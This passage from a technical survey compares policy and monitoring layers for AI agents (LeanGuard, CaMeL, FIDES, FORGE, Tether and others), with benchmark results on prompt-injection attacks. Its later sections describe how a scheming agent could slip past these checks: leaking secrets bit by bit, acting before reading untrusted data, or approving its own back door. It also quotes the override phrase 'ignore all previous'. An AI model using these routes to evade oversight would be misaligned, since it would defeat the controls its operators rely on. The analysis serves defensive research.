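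LeanGuard has three types of rule. Permits and forbids work much as they do in Cedar, and requirements are extra conditions that must hold whenever they apply. If p₁ to pₖ are the permits that apply to a call, r₁ to rₘ the requirements and f₁ to fₙ the forbids, then:

allow ⇔ (p₁ ∨ … ∨ pₖ) ∧ (r₁ ∧ … ∧ rₘ) ∧ (¬f₁ ∧ … ∧ ¬fₙ) ∧ ErrorFree

In words, at least one permit must be true, every requirement must be true, no forbid may be true, and the evaluation must have run without errors. The last condition matters when information is missing. Suppose a rule forbids changes to an order with the status "shipped", and the database returns no status. A simple evaluator would treat the missing status as different from "shipped" and allow the change. LeanGuard treats it as an error and refuses the change. This removes some of the danger in FORGE's rules, which count any fact the system cannot derive as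 false. But it helps only if LeanGuard can detect that something is missing. If the monitor missed an edit, the journal looks complete, and "no reset since the approval" evaluates to true.

Sankar and colleagues proved in Lean that the program which evaluates the formulas agrees with a separate definition of what they mean, for every policy and every history. Lean checks the proof once, when the company builds the policy, so no proof is needed while the agent works. The agent therefore cannot cause any change that the policy denies, provided that the facts LeanGuard receives accurately reflect the real state of the system and that every tool call with consequences passes through the monitor. The unnoticed edit is a failure of these conditions, so the theorem does not rule it out.

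As in *Trident*, an approval in LeanGuard covers one exact call once, and it also lapses if the relevant data change in the meantime. An example rule in AWS's *Temporal policies* has no single-use limit. It permits a sale of shares if an approval for the same stock and number of shares came within the previous hour. An agent could therefore sell 100 approved shares and, half an hour later, sell 100 more under the same approval.

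### Running totals and simultaneous calls

The share-sale rule is written in Dogwood, an extension of Cedar that AWS released in 2026. A Dogwood rule can test whether an event happened within a time window, how often it happened, how many different values it involved, or what the amounts add up to. According to InfoQ, the interpreter evaluates the condition against the event history before Cedar decides, then passes the result to Cedar as an additional fact. In effect, Dogwood maintains the `approved` field that the company's programmers would otherwise have to update themselves.

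Totals are easy to get wrong, because an agent can make several calls at once. Dogwood records a request event when the agent asks for a tool and a response event when the tool has finished. Suppose a policy caps transfers at $5,000, and the agent requests three transfers of $2,000 so quickly that all three arrive before any has finished. The verdicts depend on which events the rule adds up:

| Transfer | Total of responses | Verdict | Total of requests | Verdict |
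|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $0 | Allow | $2,000 | Allow |
| Second | $0 | Allow | $4,000 | Allow |
| Third | $0 | Allow | $6,000 | Deny |

When the agent sends three transfers at once, a rule that sums responses lets $6,000 leave the account, while a rule that sums requests blocks the third transfer and keeps the total at $4,000. Both rules work correctly if the agent makes one transfer at a time.

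Adding the current amount to the total of responses doesn't fix the first rule. For each transfer, the rule would compute a total of $2,000, still well under the cap. If the agent had already completed $3,000 in transfers, the rule would compute a total of exactly $5,000 for each of the three new ones and allow all three, bringing the true total to $9,000. In general, if n calls can be in progress at once and each can move up to c dollars, such a rule can overshoot its cap by (n − 1) × c.

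Privy, which sells software that signs cryptocurrency transactions under written policies, documents this gap in its own product. The software updates its running totals only after signing, so several simultaneous requests may pass before any of them counts. The company describes these policies as meant for "disaster prevention, not strict real-time enforcement" and recommends adding a limit per transaction, which reduces the overshoot by making c smaller but does not eliminate it.

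Summing requests can also delay legitimate transfers, because a transfer that the layer allows but the bank then rejects still counts towards the cap. When the agent is untrusted, overcounting is safer than undercounting. LeanGuard likewise records a reservation before a tool runs, so an action that the agent may take only once becomes unavailable immediately, and stays unavailable if the outcome is never known.

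The deployment machine has a similar weakness. If the agent edits the code while the tests are running, a pass applies to the old code but still moves the machine to the Tested state. An unwary approver might then approve a build that nobody has tested. The company can refuse edits while tests are running, or have the test system report the fingerprint of the build it tested.

AWS advises developers to wait for one action's response before starting another action that depends on it. If an agent doesn't wait, a rule that requires the earlier response will still block the premature request, but a limit that counts earlier responses will let it through. An agent trying to exceed the limit would therefore send its requests together.

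The history that a rule depends on can also be lost. In Amazon's service, Dogwood's rules apply only to the events of one session, the caller chooses the session's identifier, and a new session starts with an empty history. An agent that could pick the identifier could reset its transfer total at will, so the program around the model has to control the identifier. An empty history is harmless for a rule that requires an approval, because the approval is missing and the request fails. But a rule that forbids web requests after the agent reads the customer file would allow them again, because the new history has no record of the reading. A time window eventually has the same effect. The service allows windows of at most 24 hours, so this rule would lapse a day after the reading even if the customer data were still in the agent's memory. A state machine has no such limit, because it stays in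 the "file read" state until a transition leads out of it.

Dogwood also gives up automated analysis, one of Cedar's main advantages. The software that analyses Cedar policies can't handle temporal conditions, so it can't check a set of rules that includes them for mistakes such as a rule that accidentally permits everything. According to InfoQ, this is why AWS created a separate language and left Cedar unchanged. *Trident* instead gave up running totals so that software could still compare its policies. A company that needs only a few totals could sensibly keep most rules in plain Cedar and have people examine the temporal ones closely, including how they handle simultaneous calls.

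### A trial on customer-service tasks

Sankar and colleagues tested LeanGuard on τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers of a shop, an airline and a telephone company. The agent receives the company's policy as ordinary text and has tools for actions such as changing an order or cancelling a flight. A language model drafted Lean rules for the parts of these policies that a check on tool calls can enforce, and people corrected them by hand, producing 45 rules for 43 tools in 583 lines. Five Qwen models, from 0.8 billion to 27 billion parameters, each attempted 278 tasks without LeanGuard, with LeanGuard giving refusals without explanation, and with LeanGuard also telling the agent which rule it had broken and how it might comply.

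Without LeanGuard, the agents carried out at least 33 calls that the rules forbid, in 28 of 1,390 conversations. This count is a minimum because the researchers could not check afterwards whether a customer had consented. With LeanGuard, the agents carried out no forbidden calls. This is to be expected, since LeanGuard runs only the calls that its rules allow and the researchers counted violations of those same rules. The result confirms that the program worked as designed in thousands of calls, but the test did not measure breaches that the 45 rules don't cover.

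The 33 calls also show that whether a call is allowed can depend on what happened before it. Seventeen broke a rule about the order of events, such as changing a customer's account before identifying the customer. Fourteen conflicted with the current state of the data, and three were prohibited outright, with one call counted twice. A layer that checked only the tool's name and arguments could not have recognised most of these calls as violations.

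The agents completed fewer tasks when LeanGuard was enforcing the rules. They completed 72.7% without it, 68.9% with bare refusals and 70.9% with explanations. The drop with bare refusals is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.007), but the smaller drop with explanations could be (p = 0.21). With explanations, success rose slightly for the airline and the telephone company but fell from 73.9% to 66.0% for the shop. In a separate test of one model, with four attempts at each task, the shop's success rate fell even more, from 86.9% to 75.0%. A rule that lets the agent modify each order only once probably contributed to the shop's drop. The rule is stricter than the benchmark's own policy and was involved in 158 refusals.

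Explanations helped partly because agents otherwise tend to repeat a refused call. Anand and colleagues saw the same behaviour in their experiments and have their monitor suggest a permitted next step. In the LeanGuard trial, explanations reduced the number of blocked calls from 983 to 719. The share of refused actions that the agent later carried out after meeting the missing requirement rose from 5.5% to 9.1%. That share is still small, but the agent should never have taken many of the refused actions.

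Sankar and colleagues also tried having Lean correct refused calls. For 88 of the 252 refusals caused by a wrong argument, a search found an alternative, usually in a few milliseconds, and proved that the policy would accept it. Most of these corrections would have sent a refund to the customer's original payment method. The search ran only on recorded refusals after the trial, so the agents never received the corrections, and the effect on task success is unknown.

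## Capabilities and data-flow tracking

State machines suit the company's deployment rule better than its customer-data rule, because the state machine that prevents customer data from leaking also blocks the agent's access to documentation. Computer security has two finer-grained methods, capabilities and data-flow tracking. Capabilities limit what each piece of code can access, while data-flow tracking lets code use sensitive data and tracks where the data go.

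### The confused deputy

A capability is an unforgeable reference that both names a resource and grants the right to use it. A file name such as `billing/invoice.py` only identifies the file. Anyone can type it, so the system must decide separately whether they may open the file. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers, about what can go wrong when naming and permission are separate.

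Tymshare's compiler stored usage statistics in its own directory, SYSX, and had permission to write files there. Users could also give the compiler the name of a file for debugging output. SYSX also contained the company's billing records, in a file called BILL. A user learned this name and gave it to the compiler as the debugging output file. The user had no permission to change BILL, but the compiler did, so the operating system let the compiler overwrite the file, and Tymshare lost its billing information.

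Hardy considered having the compiler check file names, but some users could have good reasons to write to SYSX, and the list of sensitive files would keep changing. The underlying problem was that the compiler had authority from two sources, its own permission and the user's, and no way to specify which one to use. Tymshare added a system call for choosing between the two, but some programs soon needed more than two. The condition for opening a file eventually contained fourteen logical operators.

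In a capability system, the compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and the user would pass it another capability for the debugging output. The compiler would write the output through the user's capability and never handle a file name. A user without a capability for BILL could not direct the debugging output there.

An agent can be a confused deputy too. Someone who writes a malicious documentation page can't open the customer file, but the maintenance agent can, and text on the page may lead it to do so. Capabilities only partly solve this problem, because the agent needs both the file and the web for its work, and the model may respond to the page by using capabilities that the company gave it for other purposes.

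Capabilities are more effective inside the programs that the agent starts, where they enforce least privilege. A test process that holds only the capabilities for reading the code and writing a report can't reach anything else, even if a planted test names other resources. The model only produces text, so it can't hold an unforgeable reference. The program around the model has to hold the capabilities and let the model refer to them by name.

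### CaMeL's tags on values

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025, uses the word "capability" differently. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes its design. One language model, the planner, receives the user's request and writes a plan as a short program in restricted Python. The planner never reads untrusted material. A second model, which has no tools, reads that material and returns values such as a name or a date. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the plan and calls the tools.

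The interpreter tags every value with where it came from and who may read it. CaMeL calls these tags capabilities. Before each tool call, a policy written as a Python function checks the call, its arguments and their tags, then allows or refuses the call.

Suppose a user asks the agent to find Bob's email address in a chat channel and send him the time of a meeting. An attacker who posts in the channel can't add a step to the plan, because the planner never reads the channel. But the post might trick the second model into returning the attacker's address as Bob's. That address would carry a tag naming the channel as its source, so a policy that allows only recipients from trusted sources would block the message.

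A CaMeL tag restricts where a value can go, unlike a classical capability, which expands what its holder can do. The tag is a label, a mark that records how secret or trustworthy the data is and carries over to anything a program derives from it.

Nikolaou and colleagues check CaMeL's plan before it runs. Like *Agentproof*, which checks fixed graphs of steps, their program searches the plan for a path that breaks a rule, such as one that disconnects a computer from the network without approval. It shows any such path to the planner, which can repair the plan before the agent makes any tool calls. The search assumes that a loop may run any number of times, so it may reject some safe plans.

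### Checking capabilities before the code runs

*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses capabilities in Hardy's sense. In its system, TACIT, the agent submits short programs in Scala instead of calling tools one at a time. Scala's compiler checks types, which describe what kind of value each expression produces, such as text or a number. In TACIT, a type also lists the capabilities that a value may use. If `f` is a capability for a file, a function that writes text to that file has the type `String ->{f} Unit`, where `Unit` means it returns nothing useful. The type `String -> Int` lists no capabilities, so a function with that type is pure, meaning it can compute a number from a text but can't write to a file, send a message or have any other outside effect.

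Secret data reach the agent's code in a wrapper called `Classified`. The code can't open the wrapper, but it can supply a function to apply to the contents. The compiler accepts only pure functions, and the result comes back in another wrapper. For example, the maintenance agent could count the customer records with malformed dates. If its function also sent the records to an outside address, the function's type would list the network capability and the compiler would reject the program before it ran.

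This works only if the compiler can't lose track of a capability. TACIT therefore forbids features such as unchecked casts, which let a program treat a value as having a different type. It can't forbid exceptions, the errors that interrupt a program, because almost any program might run out of memory or divide by zero. An agent could use them to leak data, for example by crashing the program only if a certain customer is in debt. TACIT catches exceptions while the program runs and turns them into ordinary failure values, which can go back into the wrapper.

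| | Hardy | CaMeL | TACIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a capability is | A reference held by a program | A tag on a value | A Scala object whose use appears in types |
| Effect | Lets its holder use a resource | Restricts where the value may go | Lets code use a resource |
| Main check | When a program uses the reference | Before each tool call | Before the code runs |

The type check covers every possible input and adds no runtime monitoring overhead, but it makes the compiler, TACIT's library and the runtime part of the trusted computing base. TACIT can also let an auxiliary language model summarise secret text. Type checking can't guarantee that the service behind that model keeps no data from each request, so the company has to ensure this.

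Odersky and colleagues found no significant loss in task performance when agents wrote code in this style. But the wrapper may hide too much from the maintenance agent. Even the number of malformed dates is wrapped, so the agent's main model never receives it, although some repairs depend on how the records look. The company would need a trusted local model to examine the records, or a person with permission to reveal the result.

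### Labels and the join rule

Data-flow tracking can give the agent more freedom. Denning gave it a mathematical form in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976). The model has a set of labels and a relation ⊑, where A ⊑ B means data with label A may flow to a place with label B. The simplest case has two labels, with Public ⊑ Secret. Any two labels A and B have a join, A ⊔ B, the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both. A finite set of labels forms a lattice if every pair has a join and there is a least restrictive label.

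A policy layer then needs two rules:

- **Join rule:** if a program computes c from a and b, then label(c) = label(a) ⊔ label(b).
- **Exit check:** data x may go to destination d only if label(x) ⊑ label(d).

Denning argues that a consistent system needs this structure. If data may flow from A to B and from B to C, the system must also allow a direct flow from A to C, because a program could achieve the same result in two steps. Similarly, a system that allows c := a + b must allow c := a, since b might be zero.

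Labels can also be sets of people. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give this example of how such labels combine:

| The label records | Document x | Document y | Text derived from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may read it | A, B, C | B, C, D | B, C |
| Who may have written it | A, B, C | B, C, D | A, B, C, D |

Combining two documents shrinks the set of permitted readers, because a reader of the combined text learns something about both. It also expands the set of possible writers, because anyone who could have written to either document may have influenced the result. A system can track secrecy and trustworthiness together with pairs of labels, such as (Secret, Trusted) for the customer file and (Public, Untrusted) for a web page.

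### One command, two verdicts

Tether, the monitor for shell commands by Sistla and colleagues, stores a label for every file. In their example, an agent may upload status reports to an outside site, but a server inventory, `data/servers.csv`, must not leave. The inventory starts with the label Sensitive and every other file with Public. A rule allows an upload only if the file's label is Public. The agent then proposes three commands:

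| Step | Command | Report's label before | Verdict | Report's label after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Upload `scratch/report.txt` | Public | Allow | Public |
| 2 | Copy `data/servers.csv` over `scratch/report.txt` | Public | Allow | Sensitive |
| 3 | Upload `scratch/report.txt` | Sensitive | Deny | Sensitive |

Steps 1 and 3 are the same command, letter for letter, so a check that looked only at the command would have to treat them alike. Tether refuses the third step because the second one changed the report's label:

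label(report) := label(inventory) ⊔ label(folder) = Sensitive ⊔ Public = Sensitive

This formula does not include the report's old label, because copying replaces the old contents. If the agent next copied a public template over the report, the label would return to Public and the upload would succeed. Copying the inventory through temporary files would not help the agent, because every copy keeps the label. A rule that searched the event history for a copy followed by an upload would need a separate case for each number of intermediate copies.

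Tether also keeps a label for the agent's working memory, T, and T starts at the least restrictive level. When the agent reads a file, T becomes T ⊔ label(file). When the agent writes a file from memory, that file's label becomes label(file) ⊔ T. The copy in step 2 leaves T unchanged because the inventory's contents never reach the model.

System calls don't reveal how a process computes its output, so Tether has to assume that the output could contain anything the process has read. If a script reads the inventory and prints only "OK", Tether treats the output as if it contained the inventory, and T becomes Sensitive. The fuller version of the upload rule also checks T, so it would then stop the agent from uploading even an untouched public report to the outside site. File names need labels as well, because a script could create an empty file whose name contains a secret.

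### Recursive rules over a graph

FORGE, by Palumbo and colleagues, computes labels from the history when it needs them. In its graph of events (messages, tool calls and results), DependsOn(e, d) means that event d may have influenced event e. Five short rules define the labels and the exit check:

| Rule | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Tainted(e) ← UntrustedInput(e) | Untrusted input is tainted. |
| Tainted(e) ← DependsOn(e, d) and Tainted(d) | Anything that may depend on a tainted event is tainted. |
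| HasSecret(e) ← SensitiveInput(e) | Sensitive input has a secret. |
| HasSecret(e) ← DependsOn(e, d) and HasSecret(d) | Anything that may depend on a secret has a secret. |
| Deny(a) ← ExternalSend(a) and Tainted(a) and HasSecret(a) | An external send with both labels is refused. |

The second and fourth rules are recursive (each refers to the label it defines), so they can follow chains of any length, such as from a message to the tool result that influenced it and then to an earlier message. They have the same effect as the join rule, because an event receives every label found among its possible influences.

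Suppose a user asks an agent to summarize a vendor's document that contains a planted instruction to email internal data to an attacker. The agent reads the document, then a sensitive file, and tries to send the email. FORGE treats the email as tainted because it depends on the document, and as secret because it depends on the file. Since the email is also an external send, FORGE refuses it. In five trials of a similar attack on an agent using GPT-4.1-mini, this rule stopped the leak every time, whereas a prompt forbidding such leaks never did. With the rule in place, the agent also completed a harmless email task in all five trials.

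FORGE usually can't detect which parts of a model's input influenced its output, so it records every message in the model's history as a possible influence. As a result, it may block some harmless actions.

This rule is too weak for the company because it refuses only sends that untrusted text may have influenced. If the agent emailed the customer file by mistake before reading anything untrusted, the rule would allow it. To block that email, the company would have to drop the Tainted condition, which would also block more legitimate messages.

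### FIDES and the results on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues at Microsoft built FIDES to reduce such unnecessary blocking. In an ordinary agent with labels, a single untrusted email makes the whole conversation untrusted, so the agent can no longer take actions that require a trusted context. When a tool result has a more restrictive label than the conversation, FIDES puts the result in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name.

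For example, a user might ask for a summary of three emails to be sent as a Slack message. FIDES stores the emails in a variable, and a separate model without tools summarises them into a second variable. The main model then sends the second variable without reading either. The decision to send and the choice of recipient both come from a trusted context. However, an attacker could still write an email instructing the summarising model to produce an empty summary, and FIDES would send it unless the policy also required a trusted message body.

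AgentDojo is a benchmark that tests agents on 97 tasks in four simulated settings, with and without prompt injection. Costa and colleagues used GPT-4o as the model. Without policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. With checks, none succeeded against either. (The benchmark's own scoring counted three successes against FIDES, but the researchers inspected them and found that they were not real violations.) The checks made both agents less useful, as the shares of tasks completed without an attack show:

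| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary, with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Averaged over the four settings, FIDES completed about 50% of tasks with checks. The ordinary agent completed 42% with checks and 84% without them. Many of the banking failures were intended, because some tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy forbids. In the travel setting, GPT-4o often handled the variables badly. With OpenAI's o1 model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

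Palumbo and colleagues also used GPT-4o on AgentDojo to compare several defences. In the results below, the agent saw the user's request again after each set of tool results, which is itself a mild defence.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated request only | 14.1% | 83.7% |
| A model selects the permitted tools in advance | 3.1% | 73.4% |
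| FIDES's policy, enforced by FORGE | 0.6% | 33.2% |
| FORGE's own policy | 0.9% | 62.5% |

FORGE's policy preserves more usefulness because it judges each action and its arguments separately. It checks whether the user requested the effect and whether the destination came from an acceptable source, so the agent may still act after reading untrusted text. Palumbo and colleagues ran FIDES's policy with AgentDojo's standard agent instead of FIDES's own planner, so the 33.2% is not a fair measure of FIDES as a whole. The tool selection in the second row relies on a model's judgement and guarantees nothing, but it stopped most attacks with a much smaller loss of completed tasks.

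Newer models make these attack figures less informative. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) uses AgentDojo's Slack tasks to compare CaMeL with ELBA, a system that applies data-flow rules to agent programs written in Haskell. In both systems, every model tested resisted all 105 attacks, even without policy enforcement. Both systems still separated the planner from untrusted text, so the result doesn't show that an ordinary agent would be safe. If no attack succeeds without the policy, the benchmark can't measure how much security the policy adds, but it can still measure how many tasks the policy prevents the agent from completing.

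### Label creep

Much of that burden comes from label creep, the gradual spread of restrictive labels until they block most useful work. Suppose the maintenance agent reads one customer record. Its memory becomes Secret, and so does every file it writes afterwards. Any agent that later reads one of those files also becomes Secret. After a few weeks, the layer might treat most of the repository as customer data, even though hardly any of it is.

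Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, studied whether dividing work among several agents can prevent this. They simulated more than 9,000 tasks of 4 to 20 tool calls each, without using a language model. Each agent remembered everything it received, and no label could be lowered. The researchers measured the share of tool calls that introduced a sensitive label or ran under one.

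Direct connections between agents reduced the loss because data didn't pass through intermediaries and leave labels there. The share of possible connections that existed had a correlation of −0.96 with the measured loss. Using more agents also helped, but connecting every pair of n agents takes n(n − 1)/2 links, so going from 5 agents to 20 raises the number of links to monitor from 10 to 190. Concentrating the sensitive tools in a few agents reduced the loss too. The company could similarly let one agent examine customer records and another look up documentation.

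No arrangement eliminated the loss, as expected in a simulation that never lowers a label. The measure probably overstates the harm, since a call under a sensitive label may still be permitted. But the study shows that careful design can only delay the point at which something has to lower or remove labels.

One option is to attach fewer labels in the first place. *Sightline* (2026) estimates which inputs influenced a model's output and keeps only their labels. On AgentDojo, with an agent based on the small model Qwen3-8B, it removed 50.0% of the unnecessary labels and had misses in 3.9% of episodes. It let no attack through under a policy that protected trustworthiness. However, the estimator becomes part of the trusted computing base, like any classifier that a rule relies on.

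The alternative is declassification, an explicit decision to lower a secrecy label. The corresponding step for untrusted data is endorsement. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests that people can authorize such decisions, and cites work on asking them less often. The company could also write a small function that replaces every letter and digit in a customer record with a placeholder, and label its output Public. The agent would see the format of a date but not the date. The company would then have to trust this function, including its treatment of unusual characters.

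FIDES's design includes a more general way to relax the rules. A separate model can answer a question about hidden data with a yes or no, and the policy can treat this answer more leniently than free text because it contains at most one bit. A planted instruction can't fit into one bit, but a secret can leak over many answers. A ten-digit telephone number contains about 33.2 bits, so 34 yes-or-no answers are enough to reveal it. A policy that releases secrets this way needs to limit the number of answers as well as the size of each. Costa and colleagues did not include this feature in their AgentDojo trial.

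### Implicit flows

Information can also pass from one variable to another without any copying, which Denning calls an implicit flow. Suppose b is 1 and a program runs "if a = 0, set b to 0". Anyone who sees b afterwards knows whether a was 0. If b is still 1, they know that a was not 0, even though the program never executed the assignment.

The usual remedy is to label the program's current position, or program counter. When a program enters a branch that depends on secret data, the program counter becomes Secret, and its label joins the label of everything the program writes there. But this isn't enough if labels change only when an assignment runs. Denning shows why with a program by Fenton, in which a is secret and all other values start as Public:

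1. Set b and c to false.
2. If a is false, set c to true.
3. If c is false, set b to true.

| Secret a | c after line 2 | b after line 3 |
|---|---|---|
| True | False, Public | True, Public |
| False | True, Secret | False, Public |

In both cases, b ends up with the value of a but the label Public. When a is true, the program skips the assignment in line 2, so nothing raises the label of c. Denning solves this by analysing the program before it runs and adding an instruction that raises the label of c whichever branch the program takes.

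In *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found the same weakness in CaMeL. If a plan sends an email when an account balance exceeds a threshold, CaMeL blocks the email because the decision to send it depends on a secret. But CaMeL raises a variable's label only on the branch that runs. A plan built like Fenton's program can therefore copy the result of the comparison into a variable that stays public, then send the email if that variable is true.

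Their other criticism concerns the loop around CaMeL's interpreter that tries again after a failure. This loop doesn't track labels, even though whether the policy blocked an attempt can depend on a secret. A program can use each attempt to reveal one more bit until it has leaked the whole secret. Denning warned in 1976 of a similar danger, in which a program deliberately causes violations so that its owner can read the secret from the log of refusals.

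CaMeL's structure partly answers the first criticism. The leak requires a plan with this unusual pattern, and untrusted text can't introduce one because it never reaches the planner. This defence assumes an honest planner, but even an honest one might write such a pattern by accident. According to Garby and colleagues, CaMeL's developers called a formal treatment a "crucial direction" for further work.

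FIDES deliberately does not block implicit flows. Costa and colleagues prove a weaker property, explicit secrecy, which covers direct transfers of data but not what an observer can infer from the agent's choice of actions. They argue that full protection would essentially forbid the agent from using any tool with publicly visible effects after using one that may read secrets. For the maintenance agent, this would bring back the two-state machine that bans web requests after the agent has read the customer file. Garby and colleagues accept that the choice is defensible, but object that a reviewer can't tell from a given run whether the system allowed an intended release or a real leak.

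Other systems track implicit flows by examining the plan or code in advance. *SPA* (2026) checks a plan before running it and joins the program counter's label into the label of every step. If a plan loops over secret records, every step inside the loop counts as depending on those records. TACIT's types also prevent a program from sending a message in a branch that depends on a secret, because code can examine wrapped data only inside a pure function, which cannot have outside effects.

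Garby and colleagues built a small programming language, LLMbda, in which every value and every conversation with a model carries a label. The language stops a program that tries to change something public while the program counter is Secret. In Fenton's program, the run with a = false would stop at line 2, while the run with a = true would finish. An observer could still learn a from whether the program finished, but the program couldn't continue and leak a second bit in the same way.

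They proved in Lean that every program in the language has a property called termination-insensitive noninterference. Take two runs whose inputs differ only in their secrets, and let p and q be the probabilities that each run never finishes, which includes runs that the system stops. The theorem implies that the distributions of public results satisfy:

statistical distance ≤ (p + q) / 2

Here, statistical distance is half the sum of the differences in probability over all visible results. If both runs always finish, the distance is zero and the public results reveal nothing about the secrets. If one run fails to finish in 10% of cases and the other always finishes, the distance is at most 5%. The theorem covers programs that a model writes while the agent is working. A company can still allow exceptions through an `endorse` instruction, which reviewers can find by searching the code.

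In a first test, the stronger guarantee did not make the agent much less useful. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, an agent written in LLMbda completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did with its policy checks off. Turning those checks on halved CaMeL's success rate. Two of 1,296 attacks on the LLMbda agent succeeded.

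## Which guarantees survive when the agent itself is the adversary

Outsiders can't get a plan like Fenton's into CaMeL, but a scheming planner could write one and repeat the pattern for each bit of the customer file. The planner would not have to read the file, because the interpreter would copy it, and the copy would leave with a public label.

Developers built CaMeL and most similar systems against prompt injection, where the hostile party writes text that the agent reads and the model is at worst gullible. Under scheming, the hostile party is the model that writes the plan. This matters because a security theorem covers only the things it allows to vary. Let Safe(M, d) mean that an agent with model M does nothing forbidden when it reads data d. A theorem about prompt injection often has the form:

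for a given M and every d: Safe(M, d)

Protection against scheming requires more:

for every M and every d: Safe(M, d)

The most direct way to prove the stronger statement is to show that a property holds for every sequence of tool calls the layer allows. If all calls pass through the layer, the property then holds regardless of which model proposed them or why.

Even broad definitions of agent security can omit the model as a source of threats. Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, trace all threats to untrusted data and untrusted tools. One property they require, Instruction Integrity, is that every action can be traced to an authenticated user's instruction rather than to injected text. They credit CaMeL with enforcing this fully, but that is true only if the planner faithfully translates the user's request into a program.

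Another of their properties, Judgment Integrity, concerns the agent's decisions:

J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d)

Here q is the user's request, d is the data the agent has to judge, δ is irrelevant material that an attacker adds, and J is the decision. A scheming agent that reviews code and approves every change, including its own back door, satisfies the equation because added material never alters its verdict. Qu and colleagues' written definition also requires decisions to follow from the user's objectives, but the equation doesn't express this. They find that CaMeL and similar systems don't enforce Judgment Integrity at all, since those systems' guarantees concern tool calls and not reasoning.

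### Five threat models

A proposal for using CaMeL in companies, *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), notes that the system assumes a benign first message from the user. It recommends screening this message for suspicious links and phrases such as "ignore all previous". That is no help if the message is harmless and the planner is not. The other four systems differ in how far they trust the model:

| System | Threat model | Protection that needs an honest planner | Protection against any planner |
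|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, as described in *Operationalizing CaMeL* | "the user's initial message is benign" | The plan serves the user, and its branches don't leak secrets | Policy checks on each call's arguments and their tags |
| FIDES, by Costa and colleagues | Trusts the configuration, "including LLMs" | Important actions require a trusted context | Limits on who may receive data, for direct transfers |
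| *Trident* | The attacker controls only outside content, but "None of the LLMs are trusted" | Limit on how far outside text can steer the plan | The root policy |
| FORGE, by Palumbo and colleagues | Agents themselves "may behave adversarially" | Rules that apply only after untrusted text has had an influence | Rules on identity, recipients and approvals |
| Tether, by Sistla and colleagues | "the adversary can generate arbitrary terminal commands" | Rules that apply only after the agent has read marked data | Limits on hosts, protected files and labelled data |

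All the entries in the last column assume that the layer covers every call and receives correct facts.

FIDES has one policy of each type. The first permits a consequential action, such as sending a message, only if the decision comes from a trusted context. The second lets data go only to people who are allowed to read it. Costa and colleagues observe that a system using only the first policy can still release secrets from a trusted context, and that such releases "can be assumed to be intentional". If the planner is honest, the user intended the release. But a conversation in FIDES starts out trusted, so even a scheming planner's first call would satisfy the first policy. The second policy would still stop it from sending an employees-only file to an outside address.

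FORGE's threat model includes a hostile agent, but its protection depends on which rules the company writes. Palumbo and colleagues tried two policies on an agent with classified files and an email tool. One was the rule against sending out secrets under untrusted influence, which a scheming agent could get around by sending the secret file before reading anything untrusted. The other gave the agent a security clearance and let it read only files at or below that level and email only recipients with at least the same clearance. These checks don't depend on what influenced the agent. Both policies stopped the planted attack in all five trials, so this difference doesn't appear in the results.

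Tether's seven proved properties hold for every sequence of allowed actions, but some leave gaps that a scheming agent could exploit. Three prevent the agent from sending anything to blocked hosts, contacting hosts outside an allowed list when the task has one, or changing most protected system files, whatever it has read. Two keep labelled data out of the agent's context or away from outside hosts. The remaining two deny administrator rights and further edits to protected files, but only once the agent has read sensitive or untrusted data. An agent planning sabotage could therefore ask for administrator rights before reading any such data. The proved properties would still hold, so the company would need another rule to refuse the request.

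### Control-flow integrity

CaMeL's best-known guarantee is control-flow integrity, which means that an agent's tool calls stay within a fixed plan written from trusted input. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) adapts the term from systems security, where it means that a running program follows only the paths a policy permits. The plan is a program that determines which tools run, and in what order, given the tools' results. The planner writes it using only the user's instruction and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions. Untrusted data can affect which branch of the plan the agent takes, but it can't add a branch.

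Suppose the maintenance agent's planner writes this plan:

1. Read the customer file into x.
2. Send x to an outside address.
3. Run the tests and report that all is well.

An agent that carries out exactly these steps has perfect control-flow integrity. This property prevents outsiders from hijacking a plan, so it offers no protection when the plan's author is the adversary.

CaMeL's policy checks are separate and still apply. At step 2, x is tagged as readable only by employees, so the policy refuses the call regardless of who wrote the plan. Without any policies, the file would go out. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran their experiments without policies to study control-flow integrity alone, so their attack rates provide no evidence about a hostile planner.

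The experiments show that security depends heavily on which inputs are trusted. In the groups of agents tested, a coordinator gave tasks to the other agents, and each of them treated the coordinator as its user. In one attack, a database of job applicants contained a planted instruction. The coordinator handled the database text as data but pasted a summary of it into its request to a notification agent. That agent's planner treated the request as a trusted instruction, and the agent emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

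Across five models, planted attacks succeeded in 12.9% of runs on average without CaMeL and in 0.2% when every agent used it. The rate fell to zero when the interpreter also refused to send another agent any request whose wording depended on a tool's output. A scheming coordinator could avoid this last check by writing a harmful request directly into its plan, because the wording would then depend on no tool output. The other agents would treat the request as a trusted instruction.

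### Trident's influence budget

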